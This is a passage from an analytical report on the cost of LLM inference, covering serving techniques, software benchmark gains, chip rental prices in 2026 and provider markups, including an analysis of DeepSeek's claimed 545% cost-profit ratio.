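Mixture-of-experts models have a further problem, because each chip must keep reloading the weights of the experts it holds. Kimi K2.5 has 384 experts. SemiAnalysis explains that if four chips share them, each holds 96, and reading those weights limits decode. If 16 chips share them, each holds 24, and each read serves tokens from more users. The chips must then exchange data at every expert layer, which needs very fast links. On the linked rack, spreading the experts over more chips raised peak output from 4,021 to 12,587 tokens a second per chip, but that 3.1x gain comes from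 both software and better hardware.

The advantage depends on how fast each user wants answers. At 64 tokens a second per user, SemiAnalysis finds that the GB200 rack produces 8,980 tokens a second per chip and ordinary B200 servers 3,754. At 103 tokens a second per user, the two produce about the same. So the cost ratio between chips with the same rated speed can change when customers demand faster service.

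### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding uses spare arithmetic capacity to reduce memory reads. A small draft model, or an extra module built into the main model, generates the next few tokens. The main model then checks them all in one pass, reading the weights only once, and keeps the tokens up to the first one it would not have produced itself. The main model still determines the answer, so the technique does not lower quality.

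Each wrong guess wastes arithmetic. Suppose the main model checks three guesses per pass and accepts two on average. Each pass then processes four tokens but yields three, the two accepted guesses and one that the main model supplies, so decode arithmetic per output token rises by a third. In the rack model, decode takes about a third of the arithmetic time, so the whole request needs roughly a tenth more operations.

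Epoch AI estimates that the best implementations of speculative decoding triple decode speed at a fixed batch size, but raise total output only 1.6x to 2x because they don't speed up prefill. The cloud company Lambda reports that speculative decoding with three guessed tokens at each step sped up generation by 60% to 90% for Kimi K2.6 on eight B200 chips. The gain disappears once a batch is large enough for arithmetic to become the limit, because the extra operations then compete with useful work. For the same reason, speculative decoding lowers the best batch size.

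Speculative decoding lowers cost but increases the number of operations executed. An operator at a limit on executed operations would therefore have a reason to switch it off, even though it saves money in other cases.

### Multi-head latent attention

Models run attention through many heads, and each head normally stores its own key and value for every earlier token. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced and Kimi K2.6 also uses, stores one compressed list of numbers per token that all the heads in a layer share. In Epoch AI's example, the list holds 512 numbers. Ordinary heads would each store 128 numbers for the key and 128 for the value, so 64 heads would need 16,384, or 32 times as many.

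Software computes attention directly on the compressed list by merging the expansion into other parts of the calculation, because expanding the list back into full keys and values would repeat that work for each new token. Every head then compares against all 512 numbers rather than 128, so attention takes about four times as many operations. Epoch AI puts the true figure closer to 3x, because the part of the calculation that tracks token positions does not go through the merged step.

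Only decode needs the extra operations, since prefill expands the list in the usual way. For Kimi K2.6 with 8,000-token prompts, they add about a tenth to the arithmetic of the whole request, and the share grows with context length. This is usually a good trade for the provider, because decode has spare processing capacity but is short of memory bandwidth.

### Quantisation

Quantisation is one of the few techniques that speed up both prefill and decode. With eight-bit weights instead of four-bit ones, the rack would move 1,000 gigabytes instead of 500 each time it read Kimi K2.6's weights, so each read would take twice as long. The arithmetic on the weights would also take about twice as long. Quantisation doesn't change the number of operations, so a compute-rate cap would reflect the speedup only if it weighted operations by their precision.

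Engineers can also quantise only some of the numbers. Lambda raised throughput by 7% by storing the key-value cache in eight bits. For DeepSeek-V4, an open-weight model from April 2026, the serving program SGLang first used four-bit weights with eight-bit activations, the intermediate results that pass between layers. A later version uses four bits for both. PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek-V4 on GB300 with SGLang* reports that the change helped most at high throughput and caused negligible loss of accuracy.

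Nvidia likewise claims that its four-bit format matches the accuracy of formats with more bits. Both claims come from developers who benefit from faster results, and neither developer gives detailed scores. A drop of a point or two on a benchmark would matter little to most users but could affect a study that counts a model only if it reaches an exact threshold.

### Software gains on unchanged hardware

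MLPerf Inference offers the clearest test of software alone. It is a set of benchmarks that the industry consortium MLCommons publishes twice a year, and companies submit results for fixed models under common rules. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) describes the suite as open-source and peer-reviewed. Nvidia compared results for the same GB300 NVL72 rack in version 5.1, from September 2025, and version 6.0, from April 2026:

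| Model and test | Version 5.1, tokens per second per chip | Version 6.0 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77x |
| DeepSeek-R1, offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68x |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 170 | 259 | 1.52x |
| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 224 | 271 | 1.21x |

In the offline test, all the requests are available at the start and the system can batch them freely. In the server test, requests arrive over time and the system has to answer each within a time limit. The gains are larger in the server test, where the limit restricts batching and leaves more idle chip time for better software to use.

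Nvidia attributes the DeepSeek-R1 gains to faster kernels, merging several kernels into one and spreading prompts more evenly across chips. None of these alters the arithmetic the model requires. The gains also did not come from a switch to four-bit weights, because Nvidia had already quantised both models to four bits for version 5.1. Since the number of operations per token stayed the same, utilisation must have risen by about as much as throughput.

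These gains probably overstate the steady rate of progress. DeepSeek-R1 was new to the benchmark in version 5.1 and the GB300 was a new chip, so engineers had easy improvements left to make. Llama 3.1 405B was almost two years old by version 6.0, and its gains would compound to between 1.5x and 2.3x over a year if they continued. Even that may be too high for an established chip. For version 6.1, published in September 2026, HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports a best-case gain of 1.6x over version 6.0 from Nvidia's software.

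The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* warns that each company highlights the tests that suit its products. It also contrasts Nvidia's 2.7x with the 3.1x AMD reported in the same round. AMD's figure compares a new generation of chips with an old one, so it counts as a hardware gain rather than a software one.

SemiAnalysis started InferenceX because software changes so quickly that benchmark results soon go out of date, as its *InferenceMAX* explains. The InferenceX records for DeepSeek-V4 show how much the measured gain depends on the baseline. On GB300 chips, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, output at roughly 50 tokens a second per user rose from about 2,200 to 11,200 tokens a second per chip between April and June 2026. PyTorch presents this as a 5x improvement, but only the June run used speculative decoding. Like for like, the gain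 was 2.1x without speculative decoding, at 40 tokens a second per user, and 2.6x with it, at 80.

Many of the improvements let the chips hold more requests at once. SGLang had been reserving more memory than the key-value cache needed, and more accurate accounting allowed larger batches. One fix instead slightly reduced the number of operations by correcting a numerical error that had made the guesses in speculative decoding less accurate. In one run, this one-line change raised the share of guesses that the main model accepted from 0.57 to 0.70, which wasted less arithmetic.

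AMD's MI355X chip had the largest gain. SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* (2026) reports that output rose from 20.4 to 2,256 tokens a second per chip, a 110x gain, in the 26 days after the model's release. The later version also used four-bit weights. The first version was barely functional and gave each user only 2.4 tokens a second. No provider would have sold a service that slow, so almost none of the 110x gain could have appeared in market prices.

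Nvidia claims a gain of up to 5x in four months on the older GB200 for services that need fast responses. According to IT-Online, part of this comes from setting up each kernel before the previous one has finished, which shortens the pauses between them. Like the DeepSeek-R1 server result, the 5x figure is a best case for services where processors are often idle.

Software can't raise utilisation above 100%. If a well-run rack is at 11%, better software could in principle yield another 9x from the same chips and the same number of operations, but at 45% it could yield only a little over 2x. Each new model design also needs its own kernels and tuning, so part of the gain measured on DeepSeek-V4 makes up for losses that the new design introduced. Adding up the gains from successive models would count that recovery as progress.

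Benchmarks also keep machines fully loaded, which live services can't do at every hour. A provider that buys enough chips for its busiest hours pays for idle ones overnight. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has reduced usage quotas at peak hours and offered incentives to use its models at other times. Moving requests to quiet hours raises utilisation without changing the software, and neither MLPerf nor InferenceX measures this effect.

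The figures below are for throughput or memory traffic at a given rack size, and the provider's cost per token falls in proportion where the chips cost the same:

| Technique | Effect on cost | Effect on executed operations |
|---|---|---|
| Batching | Large fall: about 6x more output between 100 and 870 requests in the rack model | None |
| Chunked prefill | Up to about 1.7x more output at 870 requests in the rack model | None |
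| Separate chips for prefill and decode | Falls when each group suits its stage | None |
| Spreading experts over more chips | 3.1x more output for Kimi K2.5, partly from faster links | None |
| Faster and merged kernels | Most of the 1.2x to 2.8x gains in six months on MLPerf | None |
| Speculative decoding | 1.6x to 2x more output | Rise of roughly a tenth per request, depending on how many guesses fail |
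| Multi-head latent attention | Much less memory traffic in decode | Attention operations in decode rise 3x to 4x |
| Quantisation from eight bits to four | About half the time for weight arithmetic and weight traffic | Same count, with fewer bits per operation |

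## Cheaper chips and chip rental

Better serving software gets more work out of an hour of chip time, but the cost of that hour also changes. The cost per rated operation fell steadily for most of the past decade, but rents for the most common AI chips rose in 2026.

### What an hour of chip time costs

A company that owns its chips spreads the purchase price over the years it expects to use them. It then adds the cost of the servers and network around the chips, the building, and the electricity, plus a return for whoever financed them.

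Buyers spent more on Nvidia's GB300 than on any other AI chip in late 2025. Epoch AI's figures for its speed and performance per dollar imply a price of about $42,000. Owners commonly assume a useful life of six years. A single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

The other inputs in this table are round assumptions:

| Component | Calculation | Cost per hour |
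|---|---|---|
| Chip | $42,000 over 6 years | $0.80 |
| Share of server and network | $17,000 over 6 years | $0.32 |
| Share of building, power and cooling equipment | $18,000 over 15 years | $0.14 |
| Electricity, including cooling and other equipment | 1.5 kilowatts at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour | $0.12 |
| Return on the money invested | 10% a year on half of the $77,000 | $0.44 |
| Total | | $1.82 |

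The result depends heavily on the lifetime. If the chip and server lasted only four years, an hour would cost about $2.38. In 2025, the investor Michael Burry accused large cloud companies of assuming overly long lifetimes to overstate their profits. Epoch AI found that a leading chip typically trains its last frontier model 3.9 years after release, but older chips remain useful for other work. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent in October 2026 than in January, which supports the longer lifetime.

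A GB300 can perform up to 1.5 × 10^16 four-bit operations a second. At $1.82 an hour, a dollar buys about 3 × 10^19 rated operations. At the 11% and 45% utilisation rates estimated earlier for a GB200 rack, a dollar would buy about 3.3 × 10^18 or 1.3 × 10^19 executed operations.

### Performance per dollar

Gundlach and colleagues take their hardware trend from Epoch AI's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024). Epoch AI priced each leading data-centre chip at one-eighth of the price of an eight-chip Nvidia server, so that the figure included a share of the server and the links between chips. It then adjusted the prices for inflation and estimated how fast performance per dollar improved.

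The trend is based on comparing chips in the same number format, so it leaves out the gains from using fewer bits per number. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) gives data for 32-bit numbers and notes that AI training now mostly uses lower precision, at which chips run faster.

People use the 30% figure in two senses. In the first, a dollar buys 30% more performance each year, so a given performance costs 23% less. In the second, which Aguirre uses, a given performance costs 30% less each year, so a dollar buys 43% more. After three years, performance per dollar has grown 2.2x in the first sense and 2.9x in the second. According to Epoch AI's 2026 overview, performance per dollar doubles about every 2.5 years, or grows 32% a year, which fits the first sense.

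Epoch AI has since estimated a faster trend from chip sales. For each quarter from early 2023 to late 2025, it divided the combined rated performance of all the AI chips sold that quarter by what buyers paid for them. Performance per dollar rose 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%.

This estimate measures performance in bit-operations, which are operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore has the same measured performance. The faster trend must come from other differences, including the period covered, the weighting by sales, and the use of chip prices that exclude the server.

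Growth was also uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. Chips bought in 2025 offered 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. Assuming a steady 30% a year would therefore overstate hardware's share of the price decline in the first period and understate it in the second. The error is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because older chips stay in service and new ones take time to install.

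The estimate also makes the chips that Google and Amazon design look cheaper relative to Nvidia's. Epoch AI prices them at what the two companies pay manufacturers, while Nvidia's prices include its large profit margin.

### Energy, memory and precision

Google's chips, called TPUs, show how differently the parts of a chip can improve. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, compare five generations of the chips that Google uses for training:

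| Measure | TPU v2 (2017) | Ironwood (2025) | Total gain | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak operations per second, lowest precision each chip supports | 46 trillion (16-bit) | 4,614 trillion (8-bit) | 100x | 1.78x |
| Peak operations per second, 16-bit | 46 trillion | 2,307 trillion | 50x | 1.63x |
| Peak operations per watt, lowest precision | | | 29x | 1.53x |
| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | 700 | 7,300 | 10x | 1.34x |

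Half of the 100x gain in rated speed came from lower precision. Memory bandwidth, which limits how fast a chip can generate answers, rose only a tenth as much as rated speed.

Across the industry as a whole, memory bandwidth has recently been growing faster than arithmetic speed. An older Epoch AI report, summarised by Longterm Wiki, found that memory capacity and bandwidth doubled about every four years, while arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years. In May 2026, however, Epoch AI estimated that the total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips was growing 4.1x a year and their total arithmetic speed 3.4x. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, memory also made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips in May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024.

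Estimates of gains in energy efficiency differ less. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) implies a doubling about every two years. For whole computing clusters, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the gain at 34% a year, almost all of it from better chips.

These efficiency gains do little to lower the cost of chip time directly. Electricity is about 7% of the hourly cost of the GB300, so a chip that was 40% more efficient would cut the cost per rated operation by only about 2%. Efficiency matters more when a data centre can't get a larger power supply, because it then determines how much computing the site can run. Jouppi and colleagues say this is why performance per watt has become more important to designers than performance per dollar.

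### What a newer chip buys

The gain from moving to a newer chip depends on whether a buyer counts operations, bit-operations or memory bandwidth. The table below compares three moves between Nvidia chips. For the first two, it uses hourly rents on 7 September 2026 of $3.28 for the H100, $4.56 for the H200 and $6.75 for the B200. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports these rents from the trading platform Ornn. These chips' memory bandwidths come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. For the third move, the table uses the purchase prices implied by Epoch AI's data.

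| Move | Change in price | Rated operations per dollar | Bit-operations per dollar | Memory bandwidth per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 to H200 | 1.39x | 0.72x | 0.72x | 1.03x |
| H100 (8-bit) to B200 (4-bit) | 2.06x | 2.2x | 1.1x | 1.16x |
| GB200 to GB300 | 1.13x | 1.32x | 1.32x | 0.88x |

A customer who replaced an H100 with a B200 got 2.2 times as many rated operations per dollar by running at four bits, but only about 10% more if the model needed eight-bit numbers.

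The H200 has the same processor as the H100, with more and faster memory. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article by the venture capital firm Wing, reports that the H200 produces up to 1.9 times as many tokens as the H100 on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. At the September rents, the H200 would produce up to 37% more tokens per dollar, even though it provides 28% fewer rated operations per dollar. The typical gain would be smaller, since 1.9x is a best case.

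A chip with better performance per dollar than another manufacturer's can still cost more per token to rent. By Epoch AI's measure, Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar. But Aigazine, citing tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, reports that a million tokens from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model cost $5.13 on a rented TPU v6e and $1.06 on a rented H100. Part of the discrepancy is Google's margin on rentals, which Epoch AI's figure excludes. Aigazine's article is a brief second-hand account, so the exact ratio of rental costs is uncertain.

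Delivered output can also grow faster than rated speed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the world's capacity to serve AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while its rated eight-bit computing capacity grew 2.6x. Each unit of rated capacity could therefore serve about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. The 4.6x estimate uses a new index that accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic speed.

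Lower precision can't keep adding to these gains for much longer. AI number formats have shrunk from 32 bits to eight or four, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further. Extrapolating past trends in rated operations per dollar that include this shift will probably overstate future progress.

### Rising rents in 2026

Many companies that serve models rent their chips, so what they pay also depends on how scarce chips are. The figures for 2026 come from several price trackers:

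| Date in 2026 | H100, per hour | B200, per hour | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of year | Just under $2 | Just under $5 | Silicon Data |
| Early August | Almost $3 | $5.50 to $5.80 | Silicon Data |
| About 7 August | $2.69 | | Ornn |
| 7 September | $3.28 | $6.75 | Ornn |
| Mid-October | $2.74 | | Index of completed rentals |
| 12 to 18 October | $3.53 | | Median advertised price |

The Silicon Data figures come from 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*, and the October figures come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The October price depends on whether it is measured from advertised prices or transactions. The advertised median covers only 36 listings, and customers often pay less than the advertised price.

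*ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), which uses Ornn data, reports that H100 and B200 rents fell to about 23% below their January level in the first quarter and began to recover in April and May. By October, according to Asianet Newsable, rents had risen since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200. The H100 figure fits the other trackers, but Silicon Data's B200 prices had risen only 10% to 16% by August. It is therefore much more certain that rents for newer chips rose than by how much.

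Scott (2026) reports in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* that the cloud company Nebius also raised its on-demand list prices for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from 1 October.

These increases came while the hardware was improving. Epoch AI estimates that the H100's purchase price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, and chips with much better performance per dollar were already on sale. Companies that could not get enough of the newest chips turned to older ones, which pushed up H100 rents.

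Demand for tokens also appears to have outgrown supply. Epoch AI estimates that the number of tokens processed worldwide has grown about 10x a year, while the number the world's chips could produce with a fixed model has grown 3.4x a year. The comparison is rough because many of the tokens processed come from small models. Production of high-bandwidth memory was perhaps the tightest limit on chip supply in late 2025, and a Micron executive called the shortage the worst mismatch between supply and demand in his 25 years in the industry.

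### How higher rents change the accounting

A study that assumes hardware gets steadily cheaper will underestimate the other causes when rents rise. Suppose the price of a fixed-quality answer falls 8x in a year. A researcher who assumes hardware improved 1.3x would attribute the remaining 6.2x to other causes. But if the provider served the model on H100s whose rent rose 35%, the other causes must have lowered the price by 8 × 1.35, or 10.8x. On a log scale, hardware contributed -14% of the price decline, while the researcher reported +13%.

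Many providers move to newer chips, which makes the hardware term harder to pin down because the same move can raise the cost per bit-operation and lower the cost per operation. By Silicon Data's figures, a provider that switched from renting H100s in January to B200s in August paid about 2.8 times as much per chip-hour. Each B200 performs 2.3 times as many bit-operations as an H100, so the cost per bit-operation rose about 25%. If the provider also went from eight-bit to four-bit numbers, each chip did 4.5 times as many operations and the cost per operation fell about 37%.

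聯合新聞網 notes that customers who signed fixed-price chip rental contracts in the past two years now pay less than the market rent. If a researcher uses the market rent for a provider with such a contract, the estimated chip cost will be too high and the estimated markup too low. The market rent is still the better guide to the cost of serving one more customer, because the provider would have to rent extra chips at that price or, if its contract allows, could rent out its own.

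The data in *The Price of Progress* end in November 2025, so the 2026 rent increase doesn't affect its results, but it does affect work that covers 2026. Zhu's price index stopped falling between January and July of that year, and higher rents in the later months may have hidden continued improvements in the models. If a regulator assumed a steady hardware trend when estimating how fast operations were falling in 2026, it would probably underestimate the decline and leave a compute-rate cap looser than it intended.

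## Provider margins and price cuts

Chip rents, serving software and model design determine the cost of producing an answer, but the provider sets the price. Markup, the price divided by the cost of serving, is the only term in the price formula that can change overnight while the model, chips and number of operations stay the same.

Companies and journalists usually give a gross margin instead, which is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving. The two convert as follows:

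**markup = 1 ÷ (1 − gross margin)**

A gross margin of 50% is a markup (price divided by cost) of 2, and a margin of 80% is a markup of 5. A rise in margin from 80% to 90% doubles the markup to 10.

A company that rents its chips would show a much lower margin than one that owns them, even if both sold the same answers at the same price. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of owning an H100 at $1.17 an hour for the largest cloud companies, using surveys from July 2026. The same chip rented for $2.69 an hour in early August.

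### List prices and serving costs

Promotions change the price but not the cost. CloudZero, a company that sells cloud-cost software, lists two sets of prices for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, because DeepSeek offered the model at a 75% discount:

| Per million tokens | V4 Flash | V4 Pro, promotional | V4 Pro, standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | $0.14 | $0.435 | $1.74 |
| Cached input | $0.0028 | $0.003625 | $0.0145 |
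| Output | $0.28 | $0.87 | $3.48 |
| Active parameters | 13 billion | 49 billion | 49 billion |

DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 3.8 times as many active parameters as V4 Flash. It costs 3.1 times as much as Flash at its promotional rate and 12.4 times as much at its standard rate. If serving cost were proportional to active parameters, the ratio of price to serving cost at standard rates would be about 3.3 times as high for Pro as for Flash. The real gap is probably smaller, because Pro's 1.6 trillion weights also take up more memory. Pro's standard rate is four times its promotional rate, so a study of price trends would get very different prices for Pro depending on which rate it used.

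A company can also launch a model at a high price when it has few rivals. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, points to GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, roughly 30 times the price of GPT-4o. Du argues that prices for the best models depend less on computing cost than on perceived capability and brand. But GPT-4.5 took a lot of compute to train (3.8 × 10^26 FLOP by Du's figures) and probably cost much more to serve than GPT-4o, so the price alone doesn't show how much of the 30x difference was markup.

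After launch, the price of a closed model tends to stay the same while the cost of serving it falls. Suppose a company launches a model at three times its serving cost, and better software then raises output per chip 1.5x a year, the low end of the MLPerf gains for Llama 3.1 405B. After two years, the serving cost has fallen to 44% of its starting level, so the unchanged price is 6.75 times the cost and the gross margin has risen from 67% to 85%. Customers benefit only when the company launches a cheaper successor, and a price study would then attribute two years of serving improvements to the new model.

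GPT-4o is one exception. It cost $5 per million input tokens at launch in May 2024, and Du's comparison with GPT-4.5 implies that OpenAI had halved this price by February 2025.

A markup can also fall below 1, as it does for free chat services. A host can start selling below cost without changing its prices. If its markup is 1.2 and its chip rent rises 35%, as H100 rents did in 2026, the markup falls to 0.89. Some companies accept such losses to win customers. Others have already paid for chips that would otherwise sit idle, so they gain from any price above the small extra cost of running them, even if it doesn't cover the rent.

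Speed tiers, batch discounts and cache discounts reflect differences in both cost and markup. The surcharge for fast service can exceed the provider's cost of leaving its chips less busy. Batch customers commonly pay about half price and let the provider delay their requests for up to a day. Part of that discount reflects higher utilisation, because the provider can run the requests at quiet hours.

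Cache discounts vary widely. DeepSeek charges 1/50 of the fresh price for cached input on V4 Flash and 1/120 on V4 Pro, compared with 1/10 for GPT-5.4. For an agent that draws 90% of its input from the cache, V4 Pro's average input price is about $0.19 per million tokens at standard rates. If the discount were only tenfold, the average would be $0.33, with the same list price for fresh input and the same computation.

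Open-weight models make some of these differences visible, because many companies sell the same model. Gundlach and colleagues found that developers of open-weight models often charge much more to run them than independent hosts do. They suggest that customers trust a model's maker to run it well, and that the makers may not care much about selling to the public. They used the cheapest host's price for each open-weight model as a proxy for cost, because hosts also trade speed against price.

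### DeepSeek's disclosure

At the start of March 2025, DeepSeek published serving figures for V3 and its reasoning model, R1, covering the 24 hours to noon on 28 February, Beijing time. Baptista's Reuters report, *China's DeepSeek claims theoretical cost-profit ratio of 545% per day*, describes this as the company's first disclosure of its margins on inference.

The 545% can be reproduced from the token counts and R1 prices in The Decoder's *Deepseek's language models could deliver massive profits even priced far below OpenAI*:

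| Item | Quantity | Rate | Amount per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 342 billion tokens | $0.14 per million | $47,900 |
| Fresh input | 266 billion tokens | $0.55 per million | $146,100 |
| Output | 168 billion tokens | $2.19 per million | $367,900 |
| Theoretical revenue | | | $562,000 |
| Chip rent | 226.75 servers × 8 chips × 24 hours | $2 per chip-hour | $87,072 |

DeepSeek claimed a theoretical profit of about $475,000, or 545% of cost. That is a gross margin of 84.5%, with revenue about 6.5 times cost. The Decoder calls the 545% figure a profit margin, but a margin on revenue can't exceed 100%.

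The cost figures look sound. Each server of eight Nvidia H800 chips handled about 73,700 input tokens a second in prefill or 14,800 output tokens a second in decode. At those speeds, the day's tokens would need about 95 servers for prefill and 131 for decode, a total that matches the reported average. Rent comes to about $0.30 per million output tokens and $0.06 per million input tokens, including cached ones.

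LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) gives an independent estimate of the cost of serving DeepSeek's model. LMSYS ran the model with open-source software on 96 H100 chips and got 22,300 output tokens a second per eight-chip server. It put the cost at $0.20 per million output tokens, about a fifth of what DeepSeek charged on its chat API. Renting one server at $2 per chip-hour comes to the same $0.20, so the figure seems to leave out the servers that processed the prompts.

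The revenue estimate is much weaker. DeepSeek calculated it by pricing every token at R1's rates, although V3 was cheaper. The LMSYS comparison implies about $1 per million output tokens for the chat API, less than half R1's $2.19. DeepSeek also gave away its web and app service and charged developers less at off-peak hours. It said actual revenue was substantially lower than the theoretical figure but did not publish the actual amount.

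Some cost assumptions are also favourable. DeepSeek counted the average number of servers, while Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* gives the peak as 278. The average is a fair measure for a company that, like DeepSeek, can move spare servers to research and training at night, but a company without enough such work would have to pay for the peak all day. The $2 rent is within the $1.75 to $2.50 range that Lee's *Are frontier labs making 80+% gross margins on LLM inference?* gives for H100s on long contracts at the time. The total excludes staff, research and training costs.

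The effect of changing these assumptions is easy to calculate, although the shares of unpaid and discounted tokens here are invented:

| Assumption | Revenue | Chip rent | Markup | Profit as a share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As disclosed | $562,000 | $87,100 | 6.5 | 545% |
| Peak number of servers all day | $562,000 | $106,800 | 5.3 | 426% |
| Rent of $2.50 per chip-hour | $562,000 | $108,800 | 5.2 | 416% |
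| All tokens at half of R1's prices | $281,000 | $87,100 | 3.2 | 223% |
| Half of R1's prices, half of the tokens unpaid | $140,500 | $87,100 | 1.6 | 61% |

DeepSeek would cover its chip rent if it collected about 15.5% of its theoretical revenue. The markup of 6.5 (theoretical revenue divided by chip rent) is a reasonable estimate for a developer who paid R1's full list price, but it is too high for the service as a whole.

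DeepSeek also kept its cost down by serving each user slowly, at 20 to 22 output tokens a second. SemiAnalysis found that use of R1 and V3 on other companies' servers grew nearly 20x after R1's release, while DeepSeek's own share of the tokens fell month by month. Many customers evidently preferred other hosts, perhaps partly for faster answers. If so, anyone comparing DeepSeek's price with a faster host's would mistake some of the cost of faster service for markup.

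### Margins at OpenAI and Anthropic

Lee uses DeepSeek's cost figures to speculate about whether the leading laboratories earn gross margins above 80% on inference. The same calculation for OpenAI or Anthropic would require the number of tokens each model served, the split between cached and fresh input, and the number of chips in use, which price lists don't include.

OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1. If o1 had cost as little to serve as R1, about $0.30 per million, its price would have been about 200 times its serving cost. o1 was probably more expensive to run than R1, but OpenAI has not published its size, so the range of possible markups is very wide.

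Du argues that market power explains most of the extra price of reasoning models. R1 launched at $0.55 per million input tokens, 96% below o1's $15, and Du reasons that nobody could have profitably charged so little if reasoning were inherently expensive. DeepSeek's cost figures support this reasoning for R1, but they can't establish what o1 cost to run, since two models can reach similar scores with very different amounts of arithmetic per token.

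Du also rates companies by the quality they offer per dollar, on a scale where 1 is the best value available. OpenAI scores 0.12 and Anthropic 0.04, which Du attributes to premium pricing. But Du calculates the scores from prices and a rough measure of quality, without data on costs. Among 318 models on sale in March 2026, only two scored 1, both sold by Liquid at $0.01 per million tokens. Anthropic's low score shows that its models are expensive, which could reflect a high markup, a high serving cost or both.

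Press reports about a company's overall finances are a poor guide to its markup. The Decoder reported in early 2025 that OpenAI was losing billions of dollars. A laboratory can charge several times its serving cost for each paid answer and still lose money on training, research and free users. A reported gross margin is more useful, but its meaning depends on whether the company counts the cost of serving free users and whether its chip rent includes a cloud company's profit.

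### The price cuts of May 2024

The best case that competition lowered prices comes from the spring and summer of 2024. DeepSeek released V2 in May at $0.14 per million input tokens and set off a price war. That same month, OpenAI launched GPT-4o at $5, compared with $30 for the original GPT-4 and $10 for GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4o mini followed in July at $0.15.

Gundlach and colleagues plotted the lowest price at each level of MMLU-Pro and found that the trends changed at about the same time, around May 2024. They suggest that cheap open-weight models forced companies to price their later closed models lower. Among open-weight models alone, prices fell more slowly and evenly, as one would expect if hosts had little markup to cut.

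Du tested for the change with a Chow test, which measures how much better separate trends before and after a chosen date fit the prices than a single trend does. Du tried every possible date and found the largest improvement at 1 May 2024 (F = 5.74, p = 0.005). Du concludes that technology drove the decline until then and competition drove it afterwards.

The evidence for this is weaker than the p-value suggests. The sample has only 60 prices, 16 before the break and 44 after. Also, 0.005 is the p-value an ordinary F test gives for a date chosen in advance, but Du searched for the date, which made a large F more likely to arise by chance. Standard tables for a searched break require an F of about 5.9 for significance at the 5% level, and Du's is slightly lower.

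Du's sample of 62 hand-compiled price records also mixes models of very different quality. The test doesn't hold capability fixed, so a change in the mix of models on sale could produce a break even if no comparable model became cheaper. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 36 of the records. Only nine come from Chinese companies, five from DeepSeek and four from Alibaba, so the data can hardly show how DeepSeek's rivals in China responded.

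Du's own example of a price path doesn't show a faster decline after the break. The price of OpenAI's mid-priced models fell from $30 in March 2023 to $5 in May 2024, or about 4.6x a year, and then to $2 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, or about 2.7x a year. The structure of the market didn't change suddenly either. Du measures it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. By Du's estimates, which rely on proxies for sales, the index fell from 4,558 to 3,215 in the year before the break and to 2,290 in the year after it.

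Even a well-established break couldn't separate the effects of competition from those of technology, because the new models were technically different. DeepSeek-V2 used a mixture of experts and multi-head latent attention, which both made it cheaper to serve. GPT-4o may also have been cheaper to run than GPT-4 Turbo. If it cost half as much to run, OpenAI could have halved the price and kept the same percentage markup.

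A separate index in Du's paper, which compares quality with price, rose 4.1x during 2024, and Du attributes almost all of the rise to technological progress. But price is the index's only input, so the index would also rise if providers accepted lower margins. The paper therefore counts the same price cuts as competition in one part and as technology in another. Competition probably brought some of the 2024 cuts forward, but nobody has measured how much of the cuts came from lower markups.

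### Markups in the microprocessor industry

Economists faced the same problem with computer chips in the 1990s and had the data to solve part of it. *Why Are Semiconductor Price Indexes Falling So Fast?* (Aizcorbe, 2005) covers Intel's microprocessors from 1993 to 1999, when Intel's margin over manufacturing cost shrank from 88% to 73% of revenue as rivals put pressure on its prices and demand for personal computers weakened.

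Aizcorbe broke the fall in quality-adjusted prices into three parts. Converted into log shares, the results are:

| Component | Average change per quarter | Log share of the decline |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips for the same price | −22.3% | 91% |
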